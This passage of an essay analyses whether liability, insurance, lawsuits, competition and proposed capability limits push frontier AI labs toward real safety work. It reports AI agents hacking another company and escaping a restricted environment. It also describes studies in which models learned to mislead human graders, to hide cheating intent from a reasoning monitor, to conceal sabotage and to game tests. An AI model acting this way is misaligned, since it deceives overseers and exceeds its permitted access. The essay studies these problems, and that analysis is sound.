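Other conditions have less effect. OpenAI tells doctors who use ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information, and forbids them to use it to analyse medical images. The ban stops doctors from relying on a general chatbot to find a tumour if they obey it, but if a busy clinic ignores it, its main effect is to help OpenAI in court. OpenAI also forbids consumers to use output about a person in decisions on credit, jobs or housing, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to find out that a landlord broke this rule.

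Customers get the least protection on new products. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, and Google Cloud gives no indemnity for previews. These terms are reasonable if customers only experiment, but a customer who uses a preview for real work bears most of the risk when the least is known about the product.

These contract terms show that doubts about reliability have not forced the labs to guarantee their products' work. Customers have accepted the risk and kept buying, though large ones may negotiate better terms. The terms do not prove that labs privately distrust their models, since sellers of ordinary business software also cap their liability, often at a year's fees.

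### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract can't limit the rights of someone who never accepted it. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can sue the lab, and the $100 limit on the user's account wouldn't apply. The hospital would still have to prove its case, often by showing that the lab was negligent.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already matter in such cases. American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, which may be more than its competitors do. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio. Most tugs didn't have one either, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A lab that skipped a cheap precaution recommended in a well-known standard could face the same argument, even if every other lab had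 skipped it too.

Kierans and colleagues also point out that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm by outsiders if its security was inadequate. They want AI companies to be similarly liable when people misuse their models. This would give a lab a stronger reason to pay for protection against hacking. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate for a model with millions of users, some of whom will always be looking for a way round the safeguards.

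### Insurers start to exclude AI

Since late 2025, it has become less certain that insurers will cover companies that have taken on the risk of using AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI losses. One of WR Berkley's proposed exclusions covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

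The labs themselves have had trouble getting enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims.

Other insurers saw an opportunity to sell cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover from underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly at first and later only 85%. The policy insures reliability quite directly, but it might not cover a chatbot that was bad from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard, AIUC-1, and audits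 against that standard.

#### How insurance could pay for security

Insurers can gain from research that no single customer would fund. Suppose an insurer covers 20 companies, each with a 2% chance per year of a break-in through an AI agent that costs $50 million. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year. A $3 million testing programme that cuts the chance to 1.5% would save it $5 million. Each company would save only $250,000, so none would pay for the programme alone.

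Car insurers already pay for safety research through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which studied Waymo's crashes. Insurers could also pay for tests of AI agents and charge less to companies that use the safer ones. As Shavell explains, this works only if the insurer can see the precautions a company takes. Auditors would learn much more by trying to break into a company's systems than by checking whether it has a written policy.

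#### Why catastrophes are harder

The calculation above assumes that break-ins happen separately. If all 20 companies use the same model, one flaw could hit them all in the same week and cost the insurer $1 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

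Rare disasters are even harder to price because nobody has the data. If an AI disaster costing $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the average annual cost is $100 million. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average is $10 million. By the rule of three, an insurer would need about 3,000 years without such a disaster to rule out the one-in-1,000 chance with 95% confidence. Models change every few months, so an insurer could learn little about the next model from even a long period without a disaster.

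One way around the problem is to cap liability, as the United States did for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits nuclear operators' liability to the insurance available to the industry. Victims get paid quickly, but the cap does not limit the actual damage, as Kierans and colleagues note, so somebody else bears any loss above it.

Insurers could still require useful precautions without knowing the exact odds of harm, just as a lender can insist on a smoke alarm without calculating the chance of a fire. But insurance is likely to help most with frequent, measurable failures, such as leaked customer data, and less with the speculative dangers that Akash expected labs to neglect.

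### Bills to limit or extend liability

Legislators have proposed both raising and lowering AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would have protected developers from many lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional used their product. In return, developers would have had to publish how their models worked and where they failed. Knowing those failures could help a radiologist decide when to trust the software. But the bill would also have come close to writing a moral crumple zone into law, by making the professional answer for mistakes that only the developer could fix.

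Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the opposite in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would have treated AI systems as products, letting injured people sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also have restricted contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which could have affected most of the caps in the table above. Neither bill became law in 2025.

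Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't decide whether the lab or its customer should pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444. As introduced, it would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would lose that protection if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, or had not published safety reports. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available, and preferred consistent rules to laws that differ by state. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that publishing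 reports should not excuse a company from liability.

In the incentive model, the bill would let a lab avoid paying for its most harmful failures if it wrote a report. The public would benefit only if writing the report made disasters much less likely. A lab that was careless but not reckless would keep its protection, even though ordinary liability is supposed to discourage carelessness.

Anthropic's opposition is some evidence that it would accept more liability than OpenAI would. It is weaker evidence than a contract would be, because a company gives up little by opposing a bill, and Anthropic's terms still cap what it owes customers for its mistakes. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a few weeks before it became law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state's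 attorney general enforces it, and it doesn't give victims a new right to damages.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits.

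The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking the chatbot had been adequately tested for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This second accusation is one of safety marketing, in the sense used for Tesla. The complaints also cover AI agents that hacked other companies, such as those that broke into Hugging Face in July.

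Consumer protection law fits this kind of claim because the states can focus on what OpenAI told the public. The states also aren't bound by the arbitration clause and class-action waiver in ChatGPT's terms, which keep most users from suing together. But a court still has to compare OpenAI's statements with what the company knew at the time, and so far the public has heard mostly one side's account.

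OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them, but acknowledged that no system is perfect. It also asked for industry-wide rules. A company that pays for safeguards benefits when its competitors have to pay too, but that doesn't make the request a bad one. Meta made a similar appeal after its August 2026 settlement of claims by nearly every state, in which it agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children.

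#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit and two months before the other eight states sued.

The order of events suggests that legal pressure mattered. But Florida's suit is unlikely to have started the work, because a new version of ChatGPT probably takes longer than two months to build. Private lawsuits, bad publicity and parents' worries all came before the suit.

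It is still uncertain whether these changes make harm rarer. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate the August launch, so the complaints can't show how well the new version works. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by letting outside researchers run the same conversations on the old and new versions and publish the results.

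### A lawsuit that asks labs to stop

In November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

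If the suit succeeded, it would create the strongest release gate any of these companies has faced. But a judge would have to settle a question that divides experts, and the harm the suit is meant to prevent hasn't happened. Citing the leaders' warnings could also backfire, because a chief executive who expects frank statements about danger to appear in a complaint may stop making them, leaving the public with only reassuring ones. Courts could reduce that problem by giving more weight to what a company did after recognising a danger than to the fact that it spoke about it.

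### What claimants can recover from a failed firm

Even a strong lawsuit recovers little from a company that has run out of money. Character.AI, which offered companion chatbots, was once worth over $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

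That money usually goes to the costs of the bankruptcy and to any lenders with a claim on the company's property before injured people receive anything. Suppose those took $8 million of the $32 million and everyone else had valid claims worth $240 million. Each would receive ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. The buyer in this kind of sale can normally take over the business without its old debts, so the service can keep earning money that the earlier victims can't claim.

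Claimants may do better if they can also sue a richer company, as Vitek's patients tried to do with DuPont. Families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal to license its technology and hire its founders. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle several of those cases on undisclosed terms. Google was much more involved with chatbots than DuPont was with jaw joints. A family suing a small developer with no such partner would have only the developer and its insurer to pay a claim, so the new AI exclusions matter to victims as well as policyholders.

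The sale did produce one safeguard. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, and Character.AI later said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Adult users' data will go to the buyer.

Frontier labs are far richer than Character.AI was, but their worst failures could also do more damage. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could still be unable to pay for a disaster that cost trillions.

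### Is Anthropic a safe AI company?

Critics can also make safety claims that go beyond their evidence. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

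Anthropic has long defended its strategy by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. This could justify building a dangerous technology while warning about it, if Anthropic's presence makes the other labs more careful. But its presence could also speed up the race between them. Nobody can observe what the industry would look like without Anthropic, so the argument is very hard to test.

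The statement's main claim is also hard to test, because it doesn't set a standard that a safe AI company would meet. Perhaps no frontier lab would meet it. Many people were worried enough to sign, including some with relevant expertise, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its competitors'. The specific complaint about pausing is much easier to check, since anyone can compare the old policy with the new one.

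### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's conduct towards its own staff is even harder to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 it announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

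Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a legitimate confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. The messages to METR, the exact rule and OpenAI's treatment of people who broke it in other ways would help settle the matter, but none of these is public. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make outside testing less useful if the remaining staff hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

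### Which claims an outsider can check

Kierans and colleagues argue that labs' secrecy makes it difficult or impossible to know whether their safety measures work. That is true of many claims about what happens inside a lab, but less true of claims about its products and published promises.

| Claim | What an outsider can do now |
|---|---|
| Customers answer for their agents' mistakes | Read the standard contracts, though not the negotiated ones |
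| ChatGPT for Teens protects teenagers | Test it, and compare its failures with those of the ordinary version |
| Anthropic dropped its pause commitments | Compare the two versions of its policy |
| OpenAI misled people about its safety testing | Collect its public statements, then wait for the courts to obtain internal records |
| Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI | Read its research and public plans, but not see most of the work |
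| OpenAI's dismissals had nothing to do with safety | Compare the two sides' accounts, without the messages needed to decide between them |

Lawsuits may eventually bring some of these claims into the open, because a court can order a company to produce documents it would never publish. But the missing data in the Benavides case shows that a company may not hand over everything when asked, and if it settles before trial, the public may never see the evidence.

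## Whether the comparison holds for frontier labs

Aschenbrenner's claim that labs must pay for safety before they can earn depends on four premises:

1. Buyers or regulators will refuse AI they can't rely on.
2. Their refusal costs a lab enough to change what it does.
3. Real safety work is the cheapest way to end the refusal.
4. The same work also covers failures that customers can't see.

Each is plausible, but the claim needs all four. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. They aren't independent, since a regulator with good tests would make several of them more likely at once. But the evidence is much better for some than for others, so they need to be assessed separately.

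### Will buyers and regulators refuse?

Of the evidence from the three industries, California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving best supports the first premise. The strongest evidence against the premise is the older mammography software, which American radiologists kept adopting after a large study found that it barely helped.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that refusing to use complex models is normal where mistakes can do serious harm. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a list they compiled of about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do and helps decide how to treat them, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because developers can't foresee every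 way a complex model might fail.

Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. The example supports their point about complex models, but it also shows that hospitals sometimes use a product before anyone has found its faults.

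Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why progress is slow where errors have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but their makers needed over two decades because they couldn't let the cars crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap", and consider it a major barrier to useful AI agents.

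Companies can sell a chatbot long before it closes that gap, because users can ignore a bad answer. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, and people may have used it little for reasons other than distrust, such as habit. They still show that a product can reach many customers who use it for very little of their work.

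In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. This fits the experience of Epoch, which has automated its charts but not its research plans. The first premise therefore seems mostly true of difficult tasks but mostly false of whole products.

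### Does refusal cost a lab enough?

Cruise is the best evidence that refusal can hurt a company badly, since it lost its permit and then its owner's support. Tesla is the best counterexample, because it kept selling driver assistance across the country while its driverless taxis were limited to a few cities.

A lab's position is closer to Tesla's. When a bank won't let an agent approve loans unsupervised, the lab can still sell the bank a coding assistant. It loses only the income from work that customers keep for people. That income could eventually be enormous, and labs may need it to justify what they spend on computing. But the loss is gradual, and a lab can hope to recover it with its next model, without any special safety effort.

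#### Models that no customer has to approve

A lab can also benefit from a model it never sells. Carmakers gain little from driving their own prototypes, but a lab can use its best model to write code and help develop the next one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's own figures, which include a system used inside the company that was more capable than any it had released.

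Suppose customers' distrust delays a model by six months and costs the lab $4 billion in sales. If using the model internally during those months speeds up the next one enough to earn an extra $3 billion, the delay costs only $1 billion. In the incentive model, internal use therefore lowers D and gives the lab less reason to pay for safety. Some of the riskiest uses are also internal, so customers have no chance to refuse them.

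Narayanan and Kapoor would worry less about this, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against separating the two too sharply, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company during a test. In their November update, Kapoor and Narayanan take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If labs automate much of their research, internal use will become a larger gap in Aschenbrenner's argument.

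#### What competitors do to the price of waiting

A lab that waits until its model is safer may also lose its lead. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain how this could weaken safety across an industry. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are competing for the lead, and that a company could move faster by spending its safety money elsewhere. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

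Under these assumptions, one company cuts safety spending to move faster, and its rivals do the same to keep up. The companies can end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't usually behave this way. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected those pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers can't judge a complex model's safety and partly because many of the people harmed would not be customers.

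"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, they all gain a lot from cooperating, a company loses little if its rivals cheat, it gains little by cheating itself, and it would be a disaster for all of them if everyone cheated. The paper also acknowledges that companies entering a market later often do better than the first. If that is true of AI, a lab could wait without hurting its chances in the market.

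*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and the economists Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, finds that when enough firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. The model assumes that the first firm to build AGI wins a very large prize and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

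An invented example shows why. Two labs are racing, and winning is worth $100 billion. Whichever lab wins, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each lab $300 billion and make the prize worthless.

| What a lab can expect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to win | 0.7 × $100 billion − 0.3 × $300 billion | −$20 billion |
| It races with an even chance of winning | 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 billion − 0.3 × $300 billion | −$55 billion |
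| It drops out and its rival builds AGI | −0.3 × $300 billion | −$90 billion |
| Neither lab builds AGI | No prize and no catastrophe | $0 |

Each lab would rather race to build AI than drop out, although both would be better off if neither built it. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

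The model also has some hopeful results. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less need to hurry. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, since each has more to devote to both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A cautious government project might also help in some circumstances.

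The model's trade-off between speed and safety doesn't account for customers refusing to buy, so the model probably describes the race to build AGI better than the decision to sell a product. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments also suggests that it doubted its rivals would slow down with it, or that it could withstand the consequences if they didn't.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm moves ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is moderate, either racing or keeping pace with safety research can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Faster safety research may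 therefore not end a race unless each firm also has reason to expect the other to hold back.

### Is safety work the cheapest way out?

LumineticsCore best supports this premise, since its maker paid for a trial that could have failed and then sold a system that works without a specialist. The strongest evidence against the premise is Mercedes, which had a car that could drive itself in traffic jams but went back to selling one that the driver must supervise.

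Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about driving. They point out that Waymo, which had a reputation for being the most careful, became the market leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed. They think safety was part of the reason. That seems right for driverless taxis, because regulators could see the crashes and withdraw permits. It is less convincing for cars that a driver must supervise, since Tesla has sold millions of them while facing lawsuits and investigations.

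They don't think markets always solve the problem, either. They list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories as industries where companies competed by neglecting safety, because customers couldn't judge safety and the harm fell on others. This competition ended when regulation made the companies pay for more of the harm. Their prediction that businesses will avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many errors therefore applies mainly to errors that businesses notice and pay for.

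Labs can satisfy a doubtful customer more cheaply by asking it to check the output, offering a discount, or advertising a high score on a benchmark that mostly measures capability. None of these works well if the customer can measure the fault that worries it. A company that lets an agent change its database will soon know how often the agent deletes something, much as hospitals could read the dose on a CT scanner. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for frequent, visible failures that do obvious harm.

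Buyers could extend the delay by demanding better tests. A bank could give an agent a task the lab hadn't seen and require it to get the task right 50 times in a row. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would pass only about 61% of the time, so this test would be much harder to pass than a single demonstration. But it would still miss errors that the bank's graders can't recognise.

### Does the work cover failures customers can't see?

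Credit scoring provides the best evidence on both sides. Lenders developed tests that could detect inaccurate refusal notices, which no applicant could have checked alone. But Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model could give up, and the people the original model wrongly refused had no say.

Frontier models may learn during training to hide their failures, a difficulty that credit models don't have. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia, the concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

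Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. Graders approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 65% overall. After more training, the model still gets half right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and graders approve 60% of them, which raises overall approval to 75%. Customers would think the product had become more reliable, even though its errors had only become harder to spot.

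#### Evidence that models learn this

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found something very similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems, which came from a model before and after ordinary training on human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. The models were small by today's standards and the graders were in a hurry, though real customers often are too. Training rewarded whatever persuaded the graders, so the model could mislead them without intending to.

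A lab can make this worse by training a model against its own monitor. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model could read an AI's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the AI for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

Both experiments show that a model can appear more reliable without becoming so, though neither shows that a model would try to take over anything. This weakens the fourth premise. The concern is more serious for current models because OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes hide sabotage when told to.

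#### The case that reliability tools help anyway

Many of the tools that labs build to satisfy customers should also catch hidden faults. Labs train models on automatically graded practice tasks. If a model can pass a programming task by altering the test, training will reward it for cheating. Customers want working code, so the lab has a commercial reason to fix that task, and the fix also removes a reward for deception. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of these training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

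Other precautions work whatever the reason for a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the principle of "least privilege" from computer security, which means giving an agent access only to what it needs for its task. An agent that can't reach the payroll system, for example, can't damage it by mistake or on purpose. They also suggest making actions reversible and using simpler, more dependable systems to monitor the more capable ones. Businesses have good reasons to pay for all of these precautions.

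Labs are also helping with research on the causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose authors include staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make an unwanted trait more common. This could help a lab correct the training itself instead of catching bad behaviour afterwards.

So the reply is right about a large class of faults, but it is weakest for the ones Akash had in mind. A lab improves its tools by looking at the failures they miss, and it learns about those mostly from complaints, incidents and its own tests. It can't learn from a fault that none of these reveal. For example, Wen and colleagues found that a technique could detect models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, but not the misleading answers that ordinary training produced.

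The best way to settle the disagreement would be to plant faults in a model without telling the people who run its monitors. If monitors built for customers detect most of the planted faults, even those that leave the output looking perfect, the fourth premise is much stronger than it seems now.

### Capability limits as a new release gate

If customers can't refuse a model that stays inside a lab, labs or governments need some other way to stop it. One option is industry-wide limits, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for in November 2026, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

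Under the proposal, labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. OpenAI thinks labs must follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. In September it stopped training and testing its strongest models when an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and it says this came "at a real competitive cost".

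Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

loss = −average of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A lower perplexity is better.

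#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. Faisal gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

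| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

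Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the finished model. The third is that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways people don't intend. That would worsen the problem of models gaming their graders. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's reply, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so they might advance quickly once the limit rose.

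These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone. But Kaplan says Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements, so their positions are closer than some headlines suggested. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the results. Loss would still be useful as an early warning, since a lab can measure it before later training begins.

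#### What the gate lacks

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without those details, the proposal can't stop anything. If each lab also judges whether its own monitoring is good enough, it will have the same freedom OpenAI had with Astra.

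The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. Six AI companies signed it with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

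Existing legal thresholds may miss many models too. California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier only if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, because training methods have become much more efficient.

Even so, the exchange between the two labs may have done some good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a finding that two firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have now each published loss curves, which labs normally keep secret. But they measured loss on different data and in different units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

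A limit on development would also cover labs' internal use of their models, which customers can't influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait a set number of days after training a more advanced model before using it for AI research. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about AI improving itself. As with OpenAI's pause in September, no customer had asked for this delay. It suggests that labs will sometimes stop for reasons other than lost sales, but also that for now they decide when to stop and restart.

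### Five forecasts

These forecasts run roughly from the safest to the most speculative.

| If this happens | Then expect this | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No law or insurer demands more from the labs | At the end of 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell agents that need checking, and still limit what they pay for ordinary mistakes to roughly a year's fees | One of them covers ordinary agent errors well beyond that limit in its standard terms |
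| Labs adopt a limit on pretraining loss and nothing else | Models keep becoming more capable through reinforcement learning while their loss barely changes | Capability scores level off for a year at labs that keep to the limit |
| Large hospitals or banks buy only agents that pass repeated outside tests on unseen tasks | Within two years, agents become more consistent at those tasks faster than their average accuracy improves | Labs give up the sales, or consistency improves no faster than it did before |
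| Labs improve their monitors mainly to satisfy customers | The monitors catch planted faults that spoil the output much more often than those that leave it looking right | Outsiders run a blind test and find similar detection rates for both |
| Labs accept a limit on internal use that outside auditors can enforce | The auditors delay at least one leading model within two years | Every model passes on time, although the auditors' tests reliably fail models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe |
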